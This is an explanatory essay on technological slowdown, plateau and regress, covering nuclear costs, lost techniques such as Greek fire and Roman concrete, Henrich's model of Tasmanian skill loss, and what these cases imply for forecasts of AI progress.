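# Technological regress and plateaus, and what they mean for AI forecasts

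## What slowdown, plateau and regress mean

Technologies improve at very different rates, and some get worse. The price of solar panels fell from about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. But Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that the cost of building an American nuclear reactor rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. An analyst in the 1970s who expected both technologies to get cheaper with practice would have been badly wrong about the reactors.

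Forecasts of a technology often assume the solar pattern, as does much economic theory. Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008) point out in *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* that standard growth models treat knowledge as a stock that can stop growing but cannot shrink, because economists designed those models to explain modern economies with organised research. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) allow for more outcomes, though usually not for a fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible paths to 2030, but not decline.

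In a slowdown, improvement continues at a lower rate. In a plateau, which some sources call a stall, improvement stops and the technology stays at the level it has reached. In technological regress, a society or organisation becomes less able to use a technology, or the technology's cost or performance gets worse and stays worse.

Slowdown, plateau and regress each describe a particular measure, and different terms can apply to different measures of the same industry. Figures in Pielke (2026), *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, show that American nuclear plants generated almost the same amount of electricity every year from 2006 to 2025. Output was therefore on a plateau, but the cost of a new plant was far above its 1960s level. A technology's use can also keep spreading after its capabilities plateau. In the "progress stalls" scenario in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*,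 a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), the most advanced AI systems stop improving but people keep finding applications for them.

### Four meanings of "regress"

People who disagree about whether technologies get lost sometimes mean different things by "lost". The essay *Technically Lost* raises the possibility that no technology has ever vanished entirely, but many have gone unused for so long that nobody could readily make them again. Whether those technologies count as lost depends on what one thinks has to disappear.

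A society may lose the know-how itself. Roman builders had a mortar, Pozzolana cement, that hardened under water. In the centuries after the empire fell, people in Europe forgot how to prepare it, and according to Aiyar and colleagues they relearned or reinvented the method only in the early 13th century. When Florence announced a competition in 1418 for a design to cover its cathedral with a dome, the problem seemed almost insoluble. The Pantheon in Rome, with a dome less than two feet narrower, had been standing for almost 13 centuries, but the technique for building it had been lost. Such losses are always relative to a particular group of people. Western Europe lost much of Greek anatomy and medicine while scholars in the Islamic world kept it, and Europeans later got it back from them.

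In other cases the know-how survives but the factories, staff or supplies do not. The standard example is the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* explains that no complete set of Saturn V drawings ever existed in one place, because each contractor kept its own, so the popular story that NASA lost the blueprints is too simple. Rocketdyne, which made the engine, filled twenty volumes with technical records and taped interviews in which the people who had built it described which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned. But contractors scrapped the rocket's tooling, and the workforce moved on or retired. In 1992 Rocketdyne counted 248 people with F-1 experience still at work and another 76 retired but available. It estimated that reopening the production line would cost $315 million, apparently excluding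 the special test stands. The original development programme had cost $1.77 billion in comparable money, so the surviving knowledge was still worth a lot.

The interviews were an attempt to capture tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully record. The Space Review compares it to building a house, where the plans never explain how to hammer a nail. If everyone who can use a hammer dies, the plans are useless until somebody relearns the skill. Once a factory is gone, the know-how can be lost too as people get old.

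Cost or performance can also worsen while a technology remains in use. American companies still knew how to build nuclear reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident. These are Pielke's figures, in constant 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Pielke puts much of the blame on rules that changed during construction. The number of regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. The whole increase may not count as regress, because some of the extra money went on additional safety systems, and cost per kilowatt doesn't measure their benefits.

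The technology does not push costs up everywhere, either. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder increases in many of those countries and decreases in some. Liu and colleagues found that in China, which was not among the seven, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

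People sometimes stop doing things they are still able to do. This is not regress under the definition above, because the ability remains, but from outside the two are easy to confuse. People also often lose an ability after they choose to stop using it. NASA stopped landing astronauts on the Moon after 1972 and has since lost the ability to do so. In June 2026 Lori Glaze, the official in charge of its exploration systems, said the agency was "trying to bring back that capability", with a landing planned for 2028, according to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing*.

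American nuclear power has passed through several of these conditions. No new reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. When construction resumed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it went far over budget. Pielke reports that the US Department of Energy named an inexperienced workforce, after a 30-year pause in building, as one of four causes. The decision not to build had led to a shortage of skilled people, which raised costs. But the large rise in costs came before the pause, and Vogtle, at about $7,700 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, was cheaper than the most expensive earlier plants. Vogtle's second new reactor also cost less than its first, which suggests that some of the skill was coming back.

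The four meanings matter to a forecaster because they have different causes and recovery times. Lost know-how returns only when somebody rediscovers it, which took some seven centuries for Roman cement. Money can bring back lost factories, as long as enough experienced people are still around. Day notes in *A mighty thunderous silence* that Rocketdyne restarted a line of engines for the Delta rocket in 1989, after 21 years out of production. How soon a cost increase reverses depends on its cause, since a country can change its regulations faster than it can train a generation of welders. A mere choice can be reversed about as fast as people can make a new one, provided the staff and suppliers have not dispersed.

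Recovery also doesn't have to mean rebuilding the old object. When engineers studied reviving the Saturn V's F-1 engine in 2012 and 2013, their plan cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40. They wanted the engine's thrust and had no particular need for the 1960s method of producing it. Whether anyone could build a Saturn V today is therefore a separate question from whether anyone could build a rocket that powerful, and forecasters should specify which one they are answering.

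### Straight lines and S-curves

Charts of technological progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 40, or from 500 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances represent equal differences, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 30.

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a straight upward line means constant percentage growth. If a quantity starts at A and grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it equals A × (1 + g)^t. Its logarithm is log A + t × log(1 + g), which rises by the same amount, log(1 + g), every year. A steeper line means a higher percentage rate. A slowdown bends the line towards the horizontal, a plateau is a flat stretch, and regress is a downward slope.

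Whether progress appears to slow can depend on the chart's axis. Solar prices fell by an average of about 12% a year between 1976 and 2019. At that rate, the yearly saving was around $13 per watt at the start and about 5 cents at the end. On a linear chart, progress seems to have stopped by the 1990s, while a logarithmic chart shows it continuing. Both charts are accurate, but "the rate of improvement" in a forecast nearly always means the percentage rate.

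Solar prices also follow a learning curve, which is a regular fall in the cost or labour per unit as cumulative production grows. Our World in Data gives the fall as about 20% for each doubling of all the panels ever installed. The curve tracks cumulative production instead of time, so if annual production stops growing, each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress per year then slows even though the learning curve itself has not changed.

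No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. An S-curve is growth that is nearly exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and m is the date when y reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is k × (1 − y/L), which is the initial rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still at nine-tenths of its initial rate, and it drops to half only at the midpoint. Early data from an S-curve therefore look very much like an exponential, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate, including for AI.

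### Terms for measuring AI

Today's leading AI models learn from data during training, when a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. According to figures that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the training compute used for leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010.

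Developers also find better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that in one year a developer uses four times as much compute and its methods become twice as efficient. Effective compute has then grown eightfold. If the supply of chips stopped growing the next year while methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still double. On a logarithmic chart the line would keep rising at a third of its former slope, which is a slowdown and not a plateau. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

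A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's prediction error and its compute, data and size. As with a learning curve, error falls by roughly the same proportion each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Hobbs and colleagues stress that these are trends in past data, "not immutable rules". A scaling law also describes only prediction error and doesn't measure how much useful ability a given fall in error brings.

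Researchers measure ability more directly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks have a top score of 100%, so results on them must eventually level off even if the systems keep improving. A plateau on a benchmark may only mean that the test has become too easy.

The time horizon is an attempt at a measure without a top score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon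 refers to the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimated early on that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, describes a considerably faster recent trend. This measure also has a limit, set by the supply of long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

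### Four views

One view of technology in general is that it is rarely lost, because once a useful technique has spread, someone somewhere nearly always keeps using it. Another is that technology decays unless people practise it, so skills disappear when too few people use them and pass them on.

The other two concern AI. Some forecasters expect progress to slow as compute, data, money and other inputs run short. Others expect it to continue at its recent pace or speed up, as developers find new inputs and better methods and AI takes over more of the research.

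## The view that technology is rarely lost

In 2011 the writer Kevin Kelly said on American public radio that no species of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. According to *Technically Lost*, people online proposed eight-track tape players, radium suppositories and the corvus, a plank that Roman sailors used to board enemy ships, as counterexamples, but all of them turned out to survive somewhere in some form. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, known for the Historical Tech Tree, later defended the more careful claim that although people do forget techniques, very few useful ones have vanished without anyone recovering or matching them, and those few didn't matter much.

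### Why techniques survive

One reason technologies are rarely lost is that many copies of the knowledge exist. Fortier-Dubois gives the example of nuclear fission. In the 1930s only a handful of physicists understood it, and the discovery might have been lost if an accident had killed them all. Today laboratories, companies, governments and libraries around the world hold the knowledge.

A technique is much less likely to be lost when many groups know it. Suppose each group has a 50% chance (a made-up figure) of losing the technique in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that all n groups lose it is then 0.5^n, which is 50% for one group, about 3% for five, and less than one in a million for twenty. This result depends heavily on the groups being independent, because extra groups add little protection if a single event, such as the fall of an empire, can strike them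 all at once.

Written records can preserve a technique after the people who practised it have died, but records are often lost too. Perhaps 98 or 99% of ancient Greek and Roman literature has disappeared. When the records are gone, an engineer can sometimes take apart a surviving object and work out how it was made. Demand gives people a reason to pay for that work. McDonald's changed the recipe for its "special sauce" in 1991, lost track of the original, and in 2004 worked with a supplier to reverse-engineer it.

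Finally, different people often invent the same thing, which makes a permanent loss unlikely. Inventors came up with the submarine in 1776, 1797 and 1879, and with the percussion-fused hand grenade in 1861 and 1905. *Technically Lost* quotes these examples from Beatrice Heuser, a historian of warfare, who uses them to show how often people forgot inventions before the late 18th century. The examples also support her point, because people don't need to reinvent something they still know how to make.

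### Four famous losses

**Greek fire** is a difficult case for the view, because the Byzantine Empire's enemies badly wanted it. Byzantine sailors sprayed enemy ships through a metal tube with this burning liquid, which stuck to whatever it hit and burned even on water. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, dates its use at sea from around 673 to at least the 1180s. Emperors guarded the recipe so closely that Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls it the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world. In 814 Bulgar forces captured 36 of the tubes and some of the liquid but could not use them. The usual explanation is that each Byzantine specialist knew only one part of the system.

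Historians still do not know the recipe for Greek fire, more than eight centuries after its last well-attested uses. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that the liquid was petroleum-based and unrelated to gunpowder. In 2002 Haldon led a team that tried to recreate it and settled on a light crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian. The original may also have contained pine resin, but nobody can check without a sample.

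Other societies have also been able to spray burning petroleum at an enemy. A Chinese military manual of 1044 describes a pump-driven flamethrower in detail, when the Byzantines still had theirs, and 20th-century armies had napalm. It is also unclear whether forgetting caused the Byzantine weapon's decline. Charles gives two possible reasons: the Byzantines forgot how to propel the flame, or they lost the territory that supplied the oil.

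**Roman concrete** went out of use after the empire collapsed in the 5th century. Topalović, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Characterization of Steel and Concrete as Construction Materials*, attribute this to the end of large building projects, which left masters with no way to train apprentices. They date the revival to the British engineer John Smeaton's work in the 1750s, which led to Joseph Aspdin's patent for Portland cement in 1824. That is a gap of about 13 centuries, whereas Aiyar and colleagues give seven. The two estimates seem to use different end points, since medieval builders relearned how to make a mortar that sets under water long before anyone developed modern cement.

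Supply may have mattered here too. *Vitruvian binders in Venice* identifies volcanic ash from the Naples area in a Roman structure under the Venice lagoon, so some northern builders depended on imported ash. If trade failed, they could have run out of it while they still knew how to use it.

Modern concrete is an obvious equivalent of Roman concrete, and the world made 4.16 billion tons of Portland cement in 2022. But people admire Roman concrete for its durability, and researchers still disagree about what made it so durable. Topalović and colleagues credit the volcanic ash and hot mixing, in which builders combined quicklime, water and stone all at once. The heat left lumps of lime in the concrete that helped to seal cracks when water later got into them.

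Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, examined concrete from a latrine at the emperor Hadrian's villa and found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They think the lumps came from lime that workers had burned or soaked incompletely. They attribute much of the concrete's strength to calcite, a mineral that formed and filled the pores as the lime reacted with carbon dioxide over centuries.

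Evidence from one latrine is not enough to show how builders worked across the empire. But if Zhu and colleagues are right, some of the famous durability developed with age, and builders never had a method for producing it that could later be forgotten. Self-repair was not unique to Roman construction either. *Nanolime dispersions as active agents in self-healing lime mortars* describes evidence of it in Byzantine monuments of the 11th to 13th centuries and in a Moroccan mosque.

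**Damascus steel** is a weaker example for the view than Fortier-Dubois suggests. Smiths forged these patterned blades from wootz, a high-carbon steel from India and Sri Lanka. Topalović and colleagues say the technique disappeared in the 19th century as the supply of Indian ingots shrank. Fortier-Dubois says metalworkers can now reproduce the steel perfectly well, but *Technically Lost* reports that researchers understand its composition fairly well and still cannot reproduce it reliably, partly because the original ores, which contained traces of vanadium and other metals, have run out. On that account, the technique has been lost for more than a century. Few buyers needed it back, because Henry Bessemer's process of 1856 had made ordinary steel cheap.

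The Antikythera mechanism is a geared device from Greece, built in about the 2nd century BC, that probably calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Modern makers have built many replicas based on hypotheses about how it worked, including one in Lego, and any phone can do the same calculations. But people did lose the craft of making such fine gearwork. No device of similar complexity is known until the astronomical clocks of 14th-century Europe, some 1,500 years later.

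*Technically Lost* sorts dozens of candidates and lists only the Electronium, an early machine for composing electronic music, as a technology that nobody has since recovered or equalled. But the list can only include losses that left some trace, and nobody knows how many others there were. The Antikythera mechanism is the only surviving device of its kind, and it comes from a shipwreck. If the ship had not sunk, historians might never have suspected that such devices existed. The medieval Middle East had a printing industry that used cast tin plates, and people forgot it so completely that scholars rediscovered it only recently.

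### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectures that as long as scientific and technological efforts do not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture.

On this view, neglecting one line of research only delays a capability. Either people reach the same capability by another route, or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The history of concrete fits this well, since Aspdin did not need a Roman recipe. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues.

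The conjecture gives the "rarely lost" view less support than it appears to. It is about capabilities, so the missing recipe for Greek fire doesn't count against it. It also says only that people will obtain each capability, so it would still be true if a society gained one, lost it for a thousand years and then regained it. And it doesn't apply if research collapses worldwide, which is when losses would be most widespread.

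Bostrom acknowledges that whole regions have regressed for long periods, but all past collapses were local, and other advanced societies carried on. Bostrom adds that growing interdependence could make civilisation vulnerable as a whole. The copies in the arithmetic above would then no longer be independent.

### Objections and replies

Fortier-Dubois says that when a technology does disappear, it is usually because people stopped caring about it. This explanation is meant to cover even Europeans after the fall of Rome, who had more pressing concerns than concrete. Defined this broadly, it fits any loss, because people who cannot afford a technology, or cannot find anyone to teach them, can always be described as having other priorities.

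The claim that technology is rarely lost while people still want it can be tested if demand is measured separately from the loss, for example by checking whether people kept paying for the technique, tried to recover it, or died for lack of it. Britain's Royal Navy had adopted lemon juice as an effective treatment for scurvy by 1799. In 1860 it switched to a substitute that did not work, and the knowledge of what prevented the disease was recovered only in the early 1900s. Sailors still cared about preventing scurvy during that time, and the Bulgars likewise cared about Greek fire.

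A defender can answer that such cases are rare and that demand did bring the scurvy cure back. That is fair, but it changes the claim to something like "people will keep a technique, or recover it quickly, if many of them want it and the knowledge is not confined to one group." The scurvy case fits even this claim poorly, because the Navy lost the cure and recovery took half a century.

Even when a lost technology is eventually recovered, people go without it in the meantime. The cities of the Indus Valley had large-scale sanitation, and after they abandoned it, no society matched it until the Romans did 2,500 years later. Defenders reply that the view is about what humanity as a whole can do, and that one region often keeps what another loses, as the Islamic world kept Greek medicine. However, no other region seems to have kept the Indus sanitation technology. For a forecaster, the length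 of the gap matters relative to the length of the forecast. Someone forecasting to 2040 should count a fifty-year gap as a loss, even if recovery is certain by 2090.

Fortier-Dubois also limits the claim to today's large, connected civilisation and accepts that small, isolated populations such as the Aboriginal Tasmanians lost useful skills. Critics can say this concedes the main point, because it implies that keeping a technology depends on how many people practise it and how well connected they are. Defenders can reply that forecasts are about the modern world, so the restriction doesn't make the claim less relevant to them.

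The reply works for concrete or antibiotics. It works less well for a process that only a few dozen people at one plant understand, because the other eight billion people don't know how to do it. American weapons makers, for instance, had to work out again how to make Fogbank, a secret warhead material. The risk of loss depends on how many people can do the particular job, as Fortier-Dubois's own example of fission in the 1930s implies.

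### Exact copies of AI

AI seems to fit this view unusually well. A trained model's weights, or parameters, are a file of numbers that can be copied exactly, and the copy will work as well as the original on suitable hardware. A smith's apprentice, by contrast, took years to learn the master's skill and probably missed some of it. Research papers are as easy to copy as weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in many countries can store them, so no single fire, bankruptcy or government is likely to destroy every copy.

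Information can still be lost if nobody copies it. NASA lost its original high-quality recordings of the Apollo 11 Moon landing, probably because staff reused the tapes, and the social network MySpace lost more than 50 million files in a server crash in 2019. Many AI developers also keep their best models' weights and some of their methods secret, which leaves far fewer people with that knowledge. Even a perfect copy of the weights does not preserve the chips that run the model or the skills of the people who trained it.

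The case against outright loss is still about as strong for published models as for any technology in history, but it applies only to the level AI has already reached. Progress could plateau at that level, however many perfect copies of today's best model exist.

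## The view that skills vanish unless enough people practise them

Fortier-Dubois treats Tasmania as an exception. On the opposing view, Tasmania is an extreme case of a general pattern, in which a skill lasts only while enough people practise it and learn it from one another.

### What happened in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, across a land bridge. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, rising seas flooded the bridge and left a strait some 200 km wide. The Tasmanians had no known contact with anyone else for about ten thousand years, until Europeans arrived.

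Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gathered evidence that the Tasmanians had lost skills by the time Europeans arrived. Their whole toolkit then came to about 24 items, and the men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. This comparison alone doesn't prove a loss, because the Tasmanians may never have had some of the mainland's tools.

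The evidence for bone tools is better. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and no European observer mentioned any. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothes. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and spread grease and ochre on their bare skin, while their neighbours in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks.

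Fishing seems to have stopped too. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish apparently supplied about 21% of the Tasmanians' meat, second only to seals. Fish bones then became rarer, and by 3,800 years ago they had disappeared from sites across the island. When Europeans later caught large numbers of fish there, the Tasmanians were surprised and refused in disgust to eat any.

Other skills improved over the same period. Stone tools became smaller and finer, and Aiyar and colleagues note that Tasmanians began visiting nearby islands about 4,000 years ago, which suggests they had invented a new kind of canoe-raft. An explanation therefore has to account for the gains as well as the losses, and for why the lost skills stayed lost for thousands of years.

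### Henrich's model

Henrich argues that the flooding cut the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, N people learn a skill such as making nets, and each has a score, z, for how well they do it. Every learner tries to copy the best practitioner. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

The learners' scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Their most common score is α below the best practitioner's, and α is large when a skill is hard to learn. β measures the spread of their scores. The long tail makes the average score a little higher than the most common one, so the average learner falls short of the best practitioner by α − 0.577β.

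Two things then determine how the average score changes from one generation to the next:

- Learners copy the best person and not an average one. Among N people whose scores follow this distribution, the best is expected to beat the average by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- Copying loses α − 0.577β on average.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill:

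Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a critical population of

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

With more learners than N*, the skill improves. With fewer, it decays.

A hard skill with α = 8.5β has a critical population of about 2,760. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.37β per generation, but with 800 it falls by about 1.24β. An easier skill with α = 6β has a critical population of only about 227, so it improves in both groups. This lets Henrich explain why stone tools improved in Tasmania while bone tools disappeared. The figure of 800 is his rough estimate of the number of learners in Tasmania. He starts from about 4,000 inhabitants at contact, halves that because men and women did different work, and then leaves out children and people too old to take up new techniques. The figure of 4,000 learners before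 the flooding is only an illustration.

The formula involves an approximation, but simulations give similar results. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that simulates the model, puts the critical population at about 639 when α = 7β, compared with 616 from the formula, and about 4,806 when α = 9β, compared with 4,550.

In this model, difficulty matters much more than the number of learners. Each extra β of difficulty multiplies the critical population by about 2.7, while doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β per generation. Variation between learners helps, because a group that makes very different mistakes is more likely to produce an improvement.

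The model also explains why a lost skill might not come back. Someone may reinvent the bone needle, but with too few learners the skill decays again, perhaps before it leaves any trace for archaeologists. Henrich contrasts this with pure chance, which can also eliminate a technique in a small group. If chance alone caused the losses, useful techniques should have come and gone repeatedly, and the Tasmanian record doesn't show that.

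The slow loss of bone tools is hard to reconcile with the model, though. Among 800 people, the best practitioner is expected to be 6.7β better than the average. If skill falls by 1.24β per generation, the best person alive after five or six generations is no better than the average person used to be. Bone tools took about 4,500 years to disappear. The model can produce such a slow decline only if the skill was barely too hard for the population, or if something else was slowing the losses.

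### Who learns from whom

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that Henrich's result depends on assuming that everyone learns from the best practitioner. They draw on simulations from *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, an earlier paper by Vaesen. In those simulations, population size has no effect on skill when learners copy the majority, and matters only within a certain range of sizes when they copy someone at random. Further simulations showed no effect when children copy only a parent of the same sex. Several studies suggest that people in small-scale societies do in fact learn mainly from their parents.

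*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, says that the model needs only a little copying of the best person. Henrich's original paper included a version in which learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The equation becomes Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)], so change is slower but the critical population stays the same. The reply adds that the studies of parental teaching describe two stages, in which children learn from their parents first and later switch to somebody better if they see one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

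This is a good answer to the claim that the effect vanishes, but it is less reassuring about the threshold. The equation with p assumes that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. If they lose as much as other learners do, there must be enough people copying the best to reach the critical number by themselves. If only one learner in ten copies the best, the population would need to be about ten times larger. Population size would still matter, but nobody could calculate a real society's threshold without knowing how its members learn.

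### What counts as a complex skill

Henrich treats a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. Other researchers measure complexity by the number of parts in a tool or, following the economist Herbert Simon, by how much the parts depend on one another. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size plays a much smaller role in models that use Simon's definition.

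Counting parts can mislead as well. *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2016) gives the example of stone beads from Khambhat in India, which are plain spheres but take exceptional skill to make. Henrich and colleagues fairly reply that any theory needs some practical measure, and that their critics' own statistics rely on counting parts. Andersson and Read's more serious objection is that the equation describes how well people perform a fixed skill, not how the skill itself changes. A badly made net may also be a simpler net, which is easier to copy. In that case α falls along with quality, and the decline may stop before anyone gives up nets.

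Vaesen and colleagues also question whether people who get worse at something will stop doing it. They imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some of its members to disease, and now catches only 90. It has fewer people to feed, so it may carry on as before. It could also practise more, store more food or trade with its neighbours. Henrich assumes that people in this position switch to something simpler, but his equation doesn't imply that they will.

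### Did the Tasmanians lose hard skills?

Vaesen and colleagues say that Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what Henrich's theory predicts. According to them, the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is bone points, which they made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which took more skill.

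A change in the climate could explain the loss instead. Andersson and Read report that, with one exception, bone points in Tasmania date from extremely cold periods, when people needed sewn clothing. As the climate warmed, they needed the points less. Read had already argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for their tasks.

Henrich answers such explanations by comparing Tasmania with similar places. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, also lived on seals, birds and shellfish by a cold sea. They had bows, barbed spears, nets, bone tools and sewn skin clothing. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. In a comparison of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off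 northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland.

The comparison with Tierra del Fuego works better for hunting and fishing gear than for clothes, because Tierra del Fuego is about 10 degrees further from the equator than southern Tasmania, so its people had more reason to sew. The comparison also can't show whether the Tasmanians once had the missing equipment.

Researchers disagree even about the fishing. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has proposed that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich objects that seal bones continue up to European contact while fish bones do not. Andersson and Read accept that people stopped fishing but think they may have had good reason to. The Tasmanian diet had plenty of protein but too little carbohydrate, and the main fish at some sites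 supplied no carbohydrate and little fat.

Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never developed it. But a skill they never had is not an example of regress. If fishing is set aside, the direct evidence for a loss in Tasmania comes mostly from bone tools, which may have been easy to make and less useful after the ice age. In their 2016 reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

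### Comparing many societies

A single island can't settle whether population size matters in general, so researchers have compared toolkits across societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported an effect of population size and six did not. In four of the six, only measures of environmental risk predicted how complex the tools were. The reason may be that people make more elaborate equipment where a failed hunt is more dangerous.

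The positive results came from societies that produce their own food, including ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) similarly found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who get more practice at fewer jobs, and this could produce the same pattern without Henrich's mechanism.

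Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used the wrong population. The theory is about everyone who shares know-how, and a group of 500 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a network of many thousands. The objection is sound, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure those contacts. It also does little to explain the Inuit of eastern Greenland, who numbered about 400 and were isolated enough to remain genetically distinct from the Inuit further south, yet made a harpoon with 36 parts. According to Andersson and Read, Henrich now attributes the complexity of Inuit equipment to adaptation to the environment.

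Andersson and Read conclude that population size may be one of several causes of cultural complexity, but not the main one. They doubt that it limited complexity among most foragers, because a band of a few dozen people needs nearly every adult to master nearly every skill, so the skills can't be very hard to pass on. They expect population size to matter more where crafts are specialised, because even in a large society each craft then has its own, much smaller population of learners.

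### Experiments with group size

Laboratory experiments let researchers vary the size of a group while keeping other things the same. Derex and colleagues published the best-known one in 2013. As Andersson and Read describe it, participants worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In each round they chose to draw either a simple arrowhead, which brought a low but fairly certain score, or a complex fishing net, which could earn more. Before choosing, they could look at what their group had produced in the previous round. Larger groups were more likely to retain the net design, and more likely to retain both designs.

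Andersson and Read think chance could explain this. If each person had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of drawing a good net without learning from anyone else, the chance that at least one person succeeds would be 36% in a group of 2 and 97% in a group of 16. They calculated that such an effect would make group size matter even more than it did in the experiment. Performance was also worse in groups of 16 than in groups of 8.

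Derex and colleagues replied that they would expect group size to work mainly through this sampling effect. That is reasonable, since Henrich's equation includes ln N because the best member of a larger group tends to be more skilled. But Henrich's theory also requires people to learn from that member, and the result alone can't show whether the effect came from learning or luck.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In 2010 Caldwell and Millen had groups of one to three people build paper planes, with planes from the previous round as examples, and found that group size made no difference to how far the planes flew. Critics said a paper plane was too easy to copy. Two experiments in 2014, by Muthukrishna and colleagues and by Kempe and Mesoudi, compared single learners with groups of five and three respectively. The groups did better after several rounds. This shows the advantage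 of having several examples to learn from, but it is weak evidence about the difference between 800 people and 4,000.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues used paper planes again in a much larger experiment, and the smaller populations improved the most. They conclude that larger populations may help only under specific conditions. The task may again have been too easy to show any loss of skill, but Henrich's equation implies that larger groups should improve faster even at easy skills, so this result counts against it.

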